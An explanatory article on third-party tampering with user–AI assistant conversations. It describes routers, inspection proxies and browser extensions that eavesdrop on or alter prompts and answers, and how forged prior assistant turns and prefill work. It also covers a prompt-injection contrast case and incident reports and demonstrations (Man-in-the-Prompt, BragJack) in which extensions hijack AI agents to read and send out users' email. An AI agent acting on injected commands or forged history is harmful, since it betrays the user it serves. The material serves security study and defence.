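# Third-party tampering with conversations between users and AI chat assistants

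## How a chat message travels and who can change it

When someone types a question to an AI chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the text passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the model, and the answer passes back through most of them. An intermediary is any software or company that handles the text along that route. Some intermediaries belong to the provider, the company that runs the model. Others belong to the user's employer, a reseller of model access, or the developer of a browser add-on the user has installed. Third-party tampering means that one of these outsiders changes the user's message or the assistant's answer. An outsider who only copies the text is eavesdropping. In both cases the user still sees an answer on the screen and usually has nothing to compare it with.

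### From the keyboard to the model and back

Suppose a user opens an assistant in a web browser, names a painkiller and asks how many tablets they may take. The question first goes to the client, the program that sends prompts and shows answers, which in this case is a web page. The client holds the question as plain text because the user has to be able to read it.

Browser extensions, such as ad blockers and spelling checkers, can access the same text. Chrome lets an extension run scripts inside the pages a user visits. According to Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts*, Google's guide for extension developers, these scripts can read and alter a page and pass information to the rest of the extension. A script's variables stay separate from the page's own, but the script and the page share the document, the structure that holds everything on display, which includes the typed question and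 the finished answer. The developer lists in advance the sites where a script will run automatically, so a spelling checker that runs on every site also runs on the assistant's site.

A desktop app or a coding agent (a program in which a model edits files and runs commands on the user's machine) may have no web page for a browser extension to read. But the client program holds the whole conversation unencrypted, so an altered copy of that program would have the same access.

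After the client encrypts and sends the question, an employer that inspects encrypted traffic on its network may be able to read it before it reaches the provider. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, defines the practice as decrypting incoming traffic, inspecting it and encrypting it again. In two of the reference systems in NIST's *Build Implementation*, from the US standards institute, the inspecting device holds one encrypted session with the user's machine and another with the server, and copies the decrypted traffic between them. The user's machine has to accept the device as the provider's site, so the employer installs its own root certificate, a file that determines which authorities can certify a website's identity. Anthropic states in the network documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that inspection proxies need no further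 configuration once the employer's root certificate is in the operating system's store and the program can read it.

Users also add intermediaries to the path themselves. An API (application programming interface) lets programs use a model, and an API router takes requests meant for several providers, forwards them and relays the answers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for each request, the router checks the caller's credential, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer as it streams back and records the usage for billing. The client only needs a new address to send to. Anthropic's *Enterprise deployment overview* distinguishes the router, which it calls an "LLM gateway", from a corporate proxy, which only routes traffic. It notes that a company can run both together, so a question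 typed in an office could pass through two intermediaries before leaving the building.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Rewriting the Response Path* that people use routers to pay less or to get round regional restrictions. They also looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large router service. A custom address made sense for 25 of these, all interactive agents or chat front ends, and 23 of the 25 accepted either a custom address or the user's own credentials. This measures how easily software lets a router into the path, not how many people use one. The sample probably leans towards software that supports routers, because it was drawn from a router's own customers.

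Inside the provider's systems, the question passes through more software. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for attaching signed evidence to model answers, lists gateways, logging programs and middleware that inserts default settings or policy text. The model may therefore receive much more than the user typed. When the provider makes these additions, they are part of the service and don't count as third-party tampering. The model then writes its answer, say "four a day", which travels back through the same places in reverse and ends on a page that browser extensions can read and edit.

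### What TLS protects

The "https" at the start of a web address means the connection uses TLS (Transport Layer Security). Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the current standard for TLS version 1.3, lists three properties the connection should have: the server proves its identity, only the two endpoints can see the data, and nobody can modify the data in transit without detection. These properties should hold even against an attacker who controls the entire network. An observer can still see the data's length unless an endpoint pads it. The owner of a café's Wi-Fi can therefore cut the user's connection and estimate how much text passed through, but cannot change "four" to "eight" without detection.

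Rescorla defines an endpoint as either the client or the server of one connection. All three properties apply between two endpoints, and none of them limits what an endpoint does with the text after decrypting it. A router on the path creates two connections and is an endpoint of both. *RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), a standard for signing web messages, explains that TLS guarantees hold over a single connection, so TLS cannot guarantee integrity or authenticity from one end to the other when the path consists of several. Its two examples are a gateway where TLS terminates and an inspection appliance in front of the client. Both setups lack end-to-end integrity, a guarantee that what one end sent is exactly what the other end received, whoever carried it.

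A browser extension works on the page, before the browser encrypts the question and after it decrypts the answer. It can therefore alter either one while the connection stays secure and the browser correctly shows it as secure.

Luo and colleagues point out that a network attacker has to break a cipher, forge a certificate or hijack a route, while a router already has the text because the user gave it to the router. They describe the failure as one of trust, not cryptography, because users agree to let the router read the traffic but not change what comes back, and the arrangement can't grant the first permission without the second. Xie and colleagues observe that the client cannot tell from outside whether the router has returned the provider's exact response or a substitute. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found some routers that injected malicious code into answers.

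### Eavesdropping, prompt tampering and response tampering

*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) was an early attempt to classify these attacks. It applies the standard triad of information security to chats. Confidentiality means only the authorised recipient has access to the conversation. Integrity means the conversation stays accurate, valid and complete, so that nobody changes it between sender and recipient without their knowledge. Availability means the service works when the user needs it.

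A fourth property, authenticity, means that a message comes from the party it appears to come from. The triad leaves it out, and the TLS and signature standards treat it separately. Authenticity can fail while the other three properties hold. If a router sent the question about tablets to a cheaper model and delivered that model's answer unaltered, the user would be wrong about which model wrote it.

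Derner and colleagues classify eavesdropping as a threat to confidentiality, and prompt tampering and response tampering as threats to integrity. In prompt tampering, an attacker changes the user's message before the model receives it. In response tampering, the attacker changes the model's answer before the user, or the user's software, receives it. For example, suppose a user asks for the daily limit on their tablets, which is four, and the limit for a half-strength version is eight. An attacker could change the question to name the half-strength version, so that the model answers eight, or change the model's answer from four to eight.

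| | User typed | Model received | Model wrote | User saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eavesdropping | How many tablets may I take? | How many tablets may I take? | Four a day | Four a day |
| Prompt tampering | How many tablets may I take? | How many half-strength tablets may I take? | Eight a day | Eight a day |
| Response tampering | How many tablets may I take? | How many tablets may I take? | Four a day | Eight a day |

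Both kinds of tampering leave the user with the same wrong number, but an investigator would find different evidence. In both cases, the provider's log would show that the model correctly answered the question it received. After prompt tampering, that question would differ from the one the user asked. After response tampering, the question would be the user's own, but the answer the user saw would differ from the one in the log.

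In the taxonomy's invented examples, a lawyer's request for precedents becomes a request for fictional cases, and a doctor misdiagnoses a patient because of an altered answer. These examples illustrate the categories and are not evidence of how often such tampering happens. The taxonomy also covers attacks on availability, such as discarding a prompt or padding it so that the answer becomes uselessly long. Users will notice a missing answer but may not notice that an answer has been changed.

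Response tampering has a further effect when software acts on the answer. Luo and colleagues divide an agent's answer into the text a developer reads and the part the software carries out, such as a tool call that runs a command. If a third party changes only the executed part, a developer who reads the text carefully may find nothing wrong while the agent acts on instructions the model never wrote.

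### Context and prefill

A language model keeps no record of the conversation between replies. It works only from its context, the text it receives when it writes a reply, which contains earlier turns only if someone has chosen to include them. *Keeping track of information*, a University of Cambridge teaching notebook, describes each call to a model as "an independent event". If the user follows up with "and for a ten-year-old?", the model can't tell what the question refers to unless the earlier exchange is sent with it.

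In many programming interfaces, the client supplies the conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer sends the full history with every request, and the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. OpenAI documents the same pattern, in which each request is independent and the client adds the model's previous answer to the next request. Developers have ordinary reasons to write assistant turns themselves, such as showing a model sample answers in the style they want.

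A single change to a reply can carry over into later requests. Suppose a router changes "four" to "eight" on the way to the user. The client stores "eight" and sends it back with the follow-up question as the assistant's earlier turn, so the model now has a context in which it seems to have recommended eight. Any party that can edit the request can also edit the old turns inside it. Anthropic asks developers to send Claude's earlier answers back unchanged, but the interface also accepts synthetic assistant turns, so the presence of text in an assistant turn doesn't prove that Claude wrote it.

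Prefill is text in the assistant's turn that someone other than the model put there. It is a normal feature, and Anthropic's guide includes a harmless example. The user turn asks for the Latin word for ant and gives three options, the developer starts the assistant's reply with "The answer is (", and the model continues with the letter C. An invented or edited earlier assistant turn is also prefill in this sense, whether an honest developer or a hostile router put it there.

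Providers have begun offering to store the conversation history themselves. OpenAI's newer interface saves each response for 30 days by default, and the client can refer to an earlier response by its identifier. Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, let later requests carry only the new messages; a thread expires five minutes after its last request. An intermediary then no longer handles the old turns again with each request, but it still handles each new question and answer once, so all three kinds of interference in the table remain possible.

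### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code that a public formula computes from a text of any length. Changing one character of the text changes the code, and with a good formula nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same code. If the user had the hash of the answer the model wrote, they could compare it with the hash of the answer that arrived to check whether "four" had become "eight". But the hash has to travel too, and a router that can change the answer can also replace the hash.

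A digital signature deals with this by using a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature and the text belong together. Without the secret key, an attacker cannot produce a valid signature for an altered text, even after collecting genuine signatures on many other texts. Backman and colleagues distinguish this from a message authentication code, where both ends share one secret key. Each end can use the code to check that the other sent the message, but cannot prove this to an outsider, because either end could have made the code.

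Signing web messages is complicated because HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages and API requests, allows intermediaries to make harmless changes such as reordering header fields. The bytes that arrive may therefore differ from the bytes that were sent, even without tampering. Backman and colleagues handle this by converting the message to a standard form before both signing and checking, and by letting the signer choose which parts to cover. They consider it impractical to define strictly which changes are safe. Several groups have proposed signing schemes for model answers, but Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model.

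### The difference from indirect prompt injection

People often discuss tampering together with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions into a document, web page or email and waits for a model to process it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise a page about painkillers, and someone has hidden in that page an instruction to recommend double the dose. The browser, router and provider may all pass on the user's message and the answer unchanged, and a signature on the answer would be valid. If the attack works, it is because the model follows text that it should have treated only as content to summarise. Derner and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as an attack on the model, and tampering as an attack on the user.

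The two attacks also need different defences. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still not protect the user from a router that edits the answer after the model has finished. Luo and colleagues stress that such a router does not need to get the model to do anything. On ASB, a benchmark of tasks for agents, their tampering redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks while still letting the user's own task succeed, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. The gap is unsurprising, because the tamperer controls the path the messages take, while the injector controls only a document. The figures are weak evidence of which attack is more common or easier to arrange.

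An intermediary might add its own instruction to the user's message and, like a prompt injector, rely on the model to follow it. This is still prompt tampering, because the model receives a different message from the one the user sent, and comparing the two would reveal the change.

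## Incident reports: malicious extensions that target chat assistants

Between September 2025 and July 2026, security researchers published reports on browser extensions that collected people's conversations with chat assistants. Most of these extensions copied text and sent it to a server. A few routed the user's prompts or web traffic through someone else's server. No researcher reported catching an extension that changed the wording of a prompt or an answer, although one contained working code for showing Gemini users a fake demand for payment.

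### A free VPN that copied conversations

Urban VPN Proxy is a free VPN browser extension that hides the origin of a user's web traffic by routing it through the VPN's servers. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that the extension was also copying users' conversations with chat assistants. The Chrome version had more than 6 million users and the Edge version about 1.3 million. Koi traced the copying to version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025, and found no such code in earlier versions.

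When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or another targeted assistant, the extension added a script to the page and replaced the browser functions that the page uses to send and receive data. Every prompt and answer passed through the extension's code, which copied them, along with timestamps, conversation identifiers and the name of the model, and sent them to Urban VPN's servers. This happened whether or not the VPN was connected, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. Koi found the same code in the publisher's other products, including an ad blocker, and counted just over 8 million users across eight store listings.

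Code in that position could change a message as easily as copy it, but Koi reported only copying. A later analysis by the antivirus company G DATA, *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026), describes the same collection in version 5.10.3 and also shows no sign of altered text.

Seven of the eight listings carried a "Featured" badge from the Chrome or Edge store. Google says its staff review each extension before awarding the badge. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) reported on 18 December that the publisher's extensions appeared to be gone from the Chrome store, but the Edge versions were still available.

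### Imitations of a chat sidebar

AITOPIA publishes a browser extension that adds a panel to any website for chatting with several models. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two extensions that copied this panel and added code to steal conversations. One had over 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge, and the other had over 300,000 users. After installation, they asked permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". If the user agreed, the extension read ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations from the page, stored them with the addresses of the user's open tabs, and uploaded everything to the operators' server every 30 minutes. Uninstalling one extension opened the other in a new tab.

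OX Security reported both extensions to Google on 29 December 2025, and Google replied the next day that it was reviewing them. By the time The Hacker News (2026) covered the case, the larger extension had lost its badge but both were still in the store. According to Hackread's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Found Collecting ChatGPT and DeepSeek Data from 900,000 Users*, people could still download them on 7 January. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote on 27 January that they were gone (*Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users*, 2026).

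Microsoft later searched data from its Defender security software and found activity from the two extensions in more than 20,000 enterprise tenants (the accounts of customer organisations). It also found that updates switched the extensions' data collection back on for users who had declined it. In some cases an agentic browser, which a model operates on the user's behalf, had downloaded the extensions without the user's explicit approval.

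The security firm Secure Annex coined the term "prompt poaching" for using an extension to capture AI conversations without the user noticing. *On the radar*, from Expel, a company that handles security incidents for its customers, mentions several dozen such incidents in a single month.

### Stolen logins and fake assistants

In January 2026, LayerX's *How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions* described ChatGPT extensions that offered small conveniences such as folders and voice downloads. Nearly all of them copied the user's session token, the code that keeps a user logged in, and sent it to the operators' server. Anyone with the token can use the account as its owner would. They can read the whole chat history, including conversations from before the extension was installed, and access connected services such as Google Drive or Slack. LayerX showed that the tokens left the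 browser, but not what the operators then did with them.

The 16 extensions had about 900 installs in total, 605 of them for a single extension. SecurityWeek noted that all were still available on 26 January. LayerX said it published early in the hope of ending the campaign before it grew.

LayerX's *AiFrame*, from February 2026, describes a campaign of extensions that posed as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and various writing tools, with over 260,000 installs. LayerX counted 30 extensions, though its list names 32. The chat panel that users saw was a web page loaded from the operators' server and laid over whatever site the user was visiting, so the operators could change it without updating the extension. On a command from that page, the extension extracted the readable text of the user's current tab and sent it back. Fifteen of the extensions also read email text from Gmail.

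Someone using one of these panels was typing directly into the operators' own page. LayerX's analysis covers the pages and emails that the extensions collected, and it does not establish which model, if any, wrote the answers. The operators could have returned any text they liked, and nobody could have discovered this from the extension's code, because the answers came from the server.

The store's response was uneven. It removed one of the extensions on 6 February 2025, but an identical copy appeared under another name two weeks later. Several others had "Featured" badges. In April 2026, SC Media's *‘AiFrame’ browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions* reported that the store had removed the original extensions. This is hard to reconcile with the report it was summarising, *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* (2026), in which the internet-records company DomainTools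 found that previously reported extensions were still available, with a few exceptions.

### Two kinds of ad blocker and a prompt optimizer

An extension called "ChatGPT Ad Blocker" appeared in the Chrome store in February 2026, after OpenAI began to show adverts to free users. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), published in March, found that its ad blocking was switched off. The extension could copy the text of the open ChatGPT page and post it to a private channel on Discord, a chat platform. DomainTools calls this theft of the full conversation, but its account of the code suggests the copies were incomplete, because the extension first removed any piece of text longer than 150 characters. That would have cut most long paragraphs and kept short prompts and titles. The upload also started from the extension's pop-up window and was labelled as a new ad report, so it could also have been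 a badly designed reporting feature.

The research group MalExt Sentry uncovered the PromptSnatcher campaign on 13 June 2026. According to Notebookcheck's *Malicious ad-blocker extensions caught secretly reading users' AI chats*, it consisted of two extensions, "Smart Adblocker" with about 80,000 users and "Adblock for Browser" with about 10,000. Both blocked adverts, but they also recorded conversations with eight assistants, up to 10,000 characters of a prompt and 30,000 of a response, and sent them to the developers' servers. The consent option mentioned "Enhanced Protection" but not chats. The extensions also recorded which model the user was talking to and whether they had a paid subscription. Cyber Security News (2026) inferred a commercial motive from how precisely the extensions collected data.

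The most recent chat-copying case dates from July 2026. *Шпион в браузере* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, reports that the researcher Jean Marie analyzed "Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain", an extension with about 100,000 users that promised to improve their prompts. Even when people didn't use the optimizer, it copied every message and answer on nine platforms, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies use internally. It also reset the consent settings to "on" each time it started. The extension encrypted what it sent, but the developer's servers issued the key, so the developer could read everything. The developer stated in the store listing that the extension collected no user data.

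### Redirected prompts, proxied traffic and a fake paywall

Some extensions route prompts through another server. Chrome lets an extension decide where searches typed into the address bar go, and Perplexity, an AI search company, uses this setting in its own extension. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025), a study by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an imitation called "Perplexity Search". The imitation sent each prompt to an unrelated server, which then forwarded the browser to the real Perplexity site. The user got the expected answer and had no reason to suspect a detour. Such a server could change a prompt before passing it on, but the study reports only interception.

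Unit 42, the same company's threat research team, published a further set of 18 high-risk extensions in 2026, with listed user counts totaling about 79,000. Three of the 18 also appear in the earlier study, so the two collections are not independent. Unit 42 describes some of the extensions as carrying out "meddler-in-the-middle" attacks, a term that could include rewriting messages.

One extension, a Chinese-English translator with 20,000 users, downloaded a file of routing rules from its publisher's server at startup and applied them to the browser's traffic. The rules determined which proxy, if any, carried each connection, and the publisher could change them at any time without going through the store. Unit 42 says the operator of such a proxy could see the traffic's destinations and metadata. TLS would still hide the content of a chat, because the connection stays encrypted through the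 proxy to the assistant's site. The extension also had access to web pages by other means, but Unit 42 didn't show it using that access or the proxy to read or change a conversation.

"Chrome MCP Server - AI Browser Control", with 1,000 users, was advertised as processing everything locally. But once the user clicked "Connect", it opened a lasting connection to a remote server and accepted more than 30 commands, including one that ran any script the server sent in the user's active tab. Whoever controlled that server could have rewritten an answer on a chat page. Unit 42 documented the commands and the live connection but did not report any use of them against a conversation. "Chat AI for Chrome", with 2,000 users, sent searches through its own site and attached an identifier that reappeared if the user deleted it. Google removed some of the 18 extensions and warned the owners of others.

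The incident closest to tampering appears in DomainTools' April report. An extension called "AI Chat to PDF" has a working feature that saves Gemini conversations as documents. On Gemini pages, it also loaded an invisible page from its operators' server, which let them display a message asking the user to pay for Google's free service. DomainTools linked the extension to the AiFrame campaign through shared developer contacts, server addresses and code. The false payment demand would change what the user sees on the assistant's page and could cost them money, but it would not alter the model's answer. The extension also tagged each message in the conversation, which DomainTools interprets as preparation for copying them.

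### Copying against altering

None of the ten cases in the table includes a confirmed change to a prompt or an answer, such as an inserted advert, a swapped link or a false statement.

| Extensions | Found by | Users or installs | What the evidence shows | Store's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity Search | Seetharam and colleagues, September 2025 | Unknown | Redirection of prompts | Unknown |
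| Urban VPN Proxy and related products | Koi, December 2025 | Over 8 million | Eavesdropping | Gone from Chrome store by 18 December; Edge versions still up |
| Two AITOPIA imitations | OX Security, December 2025 | About 900,000 | Eavesdropping | Removed by 27 January 2026 |
| 16 ChatGPT add-ons | LayerX, January 2026 | About 900 | Theft of logins | Still listed on 26 January |
| AiFrame | LayerX, February 2026 | Over 260,000 | Eavesdropping on pages and email; answers not examined | Accounts conflict |
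| ChatGPT Ad Blocker | DomainTools, March 2026 | Unknown | Eavesdropping, with longer passages removed | Unknown |
| AI Chat to PDF | DomainTools, April 2026 | Unknown | Code for a fake payment demand; answers unaltered | Unknown |
| 18 AI-themed extensions | Unit 42, 2026 | About 79,000 | Eavesdropping, redirected searches, remote control | Some removed, others warned |
| PromptSnatcher | MalExt Sentry, June 2026 | About 90,000 | Eavesdropping | Unknown |
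| Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain | Jean Marie, July 2026 | About 100,000 | Eavesdropping | Unknown |

Unit 42 discusses a campaign, first documented by the security company Socket, in which six extensions inserted affiliate tags into the pages of online shops without users' consent, so that the operators could claim commission on purchases. The same technique would work on a product link in an assistant's answer, so it is odd that nobody has reported a case. Evidence of extensions manipulating AI tools comes instead from demonstrations, such as the one in Ofonagoro (2026), *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*.

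### How a harmless extension turns harmful

Many of the people affected had installed an extension that was harmless at the time. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so someone who had chosen Urban VPN Proxy for its VPN received the chat-copying code in July 2025 without doing anything. Seetharam and colleagues compared successive versions of "DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant", an imitation with about 350 installs. The first two versions were clean, and a later one added a connection to a malicious server. The developer had also rescrambled the 8,000 lines of background code, so comparing the old and new versions turned up many meaningless differences.

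An update is especially useful to an attacker if the user has already granted broad permissions. DomainTools examined a login-code generator with over 30,000 downloads that asked for access to every website but never used it. A later version could start using that access without asking again. DomainTools calls the extension a "sleeper", but this is a prediction about what its developer will do. There is similar doubt about ModHeader, an established extension with more than 1.6 million installs. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension* (2026) reports that both companies removed it from their stores in July after the security firm Stripe OLT found hidden code for collecting browsing history. The code was disabled, and there was no evidence that data had left users' machines.

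Someone else can also take control of an extension while users still see the same name and icon. Seetharam and colleagues cite The Great Suspender, a popular extension whose new owner added malicious code after buying it. In other cases, attackers tricked developers into giving up their accounts and published updates in their names.

Chrome's current rules for extensions, known as Manifest V3, forbid them to download and run code, so that reviewers can inspect everything an extension will execute. But an extension can still download settings that change what its existing code does, which leaves another gap in store review. The ChatGPT Ad Blocker fetched new rules every hour, and AiFrame kept its whole interface on a server. According to Notebookcheck, PromptSnatcher's operators could remotely add Meta AI to the list of targets.

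### Collection that the terms covered

Urban VPN had disclosed some of what it did. Its setup screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" among the data it processed, and its privacy policy said it collected prompts and answers and disclosed prompts for marketing analytics. The policy also said it shared raw browsing data with BIScience, a data broker that owns Urban VPN's publisher, according to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025). Koi objects that people who installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the updated setup screen, and that the screen presented the monitoring as protection. The store listing advertised a feature that warned users about sharing personal data with assistants, but Koi found that switching this feature off had no effect on the copying.

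Google's rules prohibited selling user data to data brokers, with exceptions for approved uses. In January 2025, an anonymous researcher quoted by The Hacker News accused BIScience of exploiting those exceptions for browsing history by building user-facing features that supposedly needed the data. Urban VPN's warning feature would fit that pattern. Urban VPN had not answered a request for comment when Infosecurity Magazine published *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations*.

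Well-known companies collected conversations too. The Hacker News reports that Secure Annex found this practice in extensions with a million users from Similarweb, a web analytics company, and in Sensor Tower's Stayfocusd, which has 600,000 users. Similarweb began monitoring conversations in May 2025 and added a pop-up disclosing this on 1 January 2026. Its privacy policy, updated two days earlier, covers prompts, uploaded files and answers. In the policy, Similarweb acknowledges that "some Sensitive Data may be inadvertently collected or processed" and says it takes steps to remove identifiers where possible. John Tuckner of Secure Annex said it was unclear whether the practice broke Google's rules.

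All of this is eavesdropping, even if the user clicked "accept". Consent affects whether the collection is legitimate, and some collection is clearly acceptable. For example, AITOPIA discloses that its genuine sidebar stores the chats people type into its panel, and OX Security considers this proper disclosure. Users of that panel know they are talking to AITOPIA, while users of ChatGPT's website have little reason to think that an ad blocker or a traffic-measuring tool is collecting their chats.

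Google has since tightened its rules. On 1 July 2026, it announced that extensions may collect only data strictly necessary for their disclosed single purpose (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). Developers must disclose all collection prominently and tell users if their practices change after installation. Google began enforcing these rules on 1 August. The requirement to tell users about changes would have applied to Urban VPN's July 2025 update, though a developer willing to make false declarations in a store listing could ignore it.

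### Installs, victims and missing traces

The strongest evidence in these reports is the extensions' code. Several of the companies published the identifiers and fingerprints of the files they examined so that others could check the same version. G DATA did this for one of the AITOPIA imitations. It also ran its own ChatGPT session, captured the data the extension uploaded, and found the conversation in it. This shows that the extension copied chats on a test machine.

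Install counts are weak evidence of harm. Someone may have a VPN extension for years and never open a chat assistant, and the AITOPIA imitations initially asked for consent before they collected anything. The counts also depend on when someone checked. G DATA gives over 400,000 users for an extension whose identifier and version match one that OX Security had listed under another name with 600,000. Microsoft's count of 20,000 organisations comes closer to measuring exposure because it is based on activity on real machines, but it doesn't show how many conversations were taken. Researchers generally can't see what happens once the data reaches a server. Koi's statement that the chats Urban VPN collected were sold is based on the privacy policy, not on an observed sale.

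Most of the companies that found these extensions also sell protection against such threats. Koi ends its report with an invitation to book a product demonstration, and Malwarebytes ends its article about a rogue VPN with an advertisement for its own VPN. This is a reason to treat their wording with caution, though not to doubt findings that others can reproduce. Their reports may also give a misleading impression of how common the problem is, because the companies choose which cases to publish.

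Seetharam and colleagues offer a partial corrective because they started from a defined population. They screened 5,551 extensions with AI-related keywords released between 1 January and 15 September 2025, and found 154 malicious ones (about 2.8%) that nobody had reported. Many of these did not involve conversations. One group, for example, steered people towards a browser download to earn commission. The screening relied on warning signs followed by manual review, so it may have missed better-disguised extensions.

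Methods like these are better at catching extensions that copy conversations than ones that alter them. Stolen text has to be sent somewhere, and an upload to an unfamiliar server is conspicuous. An extension that replaced a link in an answer could do so on the page without sending anything, so researchers would have to find the replacement rule in the code or notice the changed text. The screening by Seetharam and colleagues did look for unauthorised changes to pages, such as injected adverts. If a widely installed extension had contained a fixed rule for rewriting answers, analysts would probably have found it when they examined the code. They would have been much less likely to notice a rule that was kept on a remote server and applied only to a few chosen users.

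## Demonstrations: what researchers showed an extension could do

No researcher has caught an extension rewriting an assistant's answers, but several have built extensions to test what one could do. In July 2025 LayerX published Man-in-the-Prompt, in which an extension sent its own questions to ChatGPT and Gemini as though the user had typed them. In September 2026 the security company Forever Security published BragJack, in which one extension gained access to the assistants built into Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, and to Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's own browser extension. Both demonstrations start with the hostile extension already installed.

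### Why an extension can write a prompt

The text box where people type to an assistant is usually part of the web page, so an extension that can change the page can also write and send its own prompt. Browsers allow this because many extensions exist to alter pages, and nothing distinguishes a text box connected to a model with access to someone's email from any other text box.

Some extensions are advertised as tools for reading, storing and writing prompts. LayerX names Prompt Archer, Prompt Manager and PromptFolder, which it says appear legitimate. A browser that blocked all extensions from prompt boxes would break these three too.

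When an extension writes a prompt this way, the provider receives it through the user's own browser and logged-in account. The provider cannot tell from TLS or the login that an extension wrote it.

### Man-in-the-Prompt

Aviad Gispan of LayerX described the attack on 7 July 2025, and the company published a second blog post, Eshed's *ChatGPT, GenAI Tools Open to ‘Man in the Prompt’ Browser Attack* (2025), on 31 July. LayerX says it tested all the leading commercial assistants. According to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, these included ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek. LayerX published worked demonstrations only for ChatGPT and Gemini, so its claim about the other three is supported only by its own statement.

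The ChatGPT extension questioned the assistant out of the user's sight and sent the answers to an outside log. It also deleted the chat, so the user would not have seen it in their history.

In its Gemini demonstration, LayerX targeted the side panel that Google adds to Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications. The panel can access everything the user can open, including files shared by colleagues. LayerX's extension could write to the panel even when the user had closed it, so it could reach the user's email, contacts, documents and meeting summaries.

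In both demonstrations, the extension wrote whole messages in the user's name, which is a failure of authenticity. Neither demonstration altered a message the user had written. LayerX says the same access would let an extension change the user's words or add hidden instructions to them. That follows from how web pages work.

LayerX claims that the extension needed no special permissions, but also writes that the attack is open to any extension "with scripting access" to the page. Chrome treats the list of sites where an extension's scripts run separately from permissions for particular browser features, so the extension most likely declared the assistant's site and requested nothing else. LayerX expects companies that score extensions by the permissions they request to rate this one as low risk. A score that also counted the sites an extension runs on might catch it, but would also flag many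 spelling checkers.

LayerX reported the Gemini problem to Google. Its account gives no reply from Google and no fix, and doesn't mention approaching OpenAI.

LayerX claimed in its post's headline that billions could be affected, but it based this on website visits, 5 billion a month in ChatGPT's case, and one person makes many visits. LayerX also found that 99% of enterprise users have at least one browser extension and 53% have more than ten. These figures are more relevant, but most of those extensions are harmless. LayerX argues that companies' internal assistants are at particular risk because their builders tend to assume that anyone who can reach them is a trusted employee. This is plausible, but LayerX supports it only with an invented scenario and did not test it.

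### BragJack

Gal Weizman of Forever Security examined assistants that can operate the browser. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes their shared design, which has two parts. One part runs inside the browser, where it can view the screen, open files and take actions. The other runs on the company's servers and sends instructions to the first. The browser part accepts instructions only from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome.

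Weizman's extension took control of the trusted page and used it to command the browser half, which extensions are not supposed to be able to do. This was possible because the trusted page is a web page, and extensions can change web pages. The extension needed two common permissions, one to change pages, which ad blockers also use, and one to change the browser's network traffic.

What the extension could then do varied a lot from product to product:

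| Product | Control of the AI agent | Other access | Public record of the flaw | Bounty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | CVE-2026-0628, fixed January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | No CVE | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | None listed | CVE-2026-55945, fixed July 2026 | $5,000 |
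| Opera Neon | Yes | None listed | No CVE | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | None listed | No CVE | $600 |

An attacker who controlled the agent could make it act as the user. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that the extension made one of the agents summarise a user's emails and send them out. Forever Security considered Comet the worst case because Perplexity had built the whole browser around its agent and given the agent broad powers.

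A CVE is an entry in the public register of software flaws. CISA scored the Chrome flaw 8.8 out of 10, and the Edge flaw has a score of 4.2. Weizman had already published the Chrome case in March 2026 under the name GlicJack, two months after Google fixed it. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome depend on Forever Security's own account, but all the vendors paid bounties for the reports, which suggests they accepted there was a problem. Trent mentions patches only from Google and Microsoft.

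The Hacker News writes that the extension needed a single click, but the table it reproduces from Forever Security lists all five attacks as needing none.

Other companies have also found weaknesses in Claude in Chrome. In May 2026 LayerX published a flaw it called ClaudeBleed. CyberInsider reports that an extension with no permissions could use Claude to steal emails, open private code repositories on GitHub and take files from Google Drive. The researchers could run any prompt, according to IANS Research's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026). In July, *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported Manifold Security's warning that hijacking was still possible after the company had alerted Anthropic several times. These may be different flaws, since LayerX's extension needed no permissions and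 Forever Security's needed two. Still, reports from three companies between May and September are better evidence of weaknesses in the product than Forever Security's report alone.

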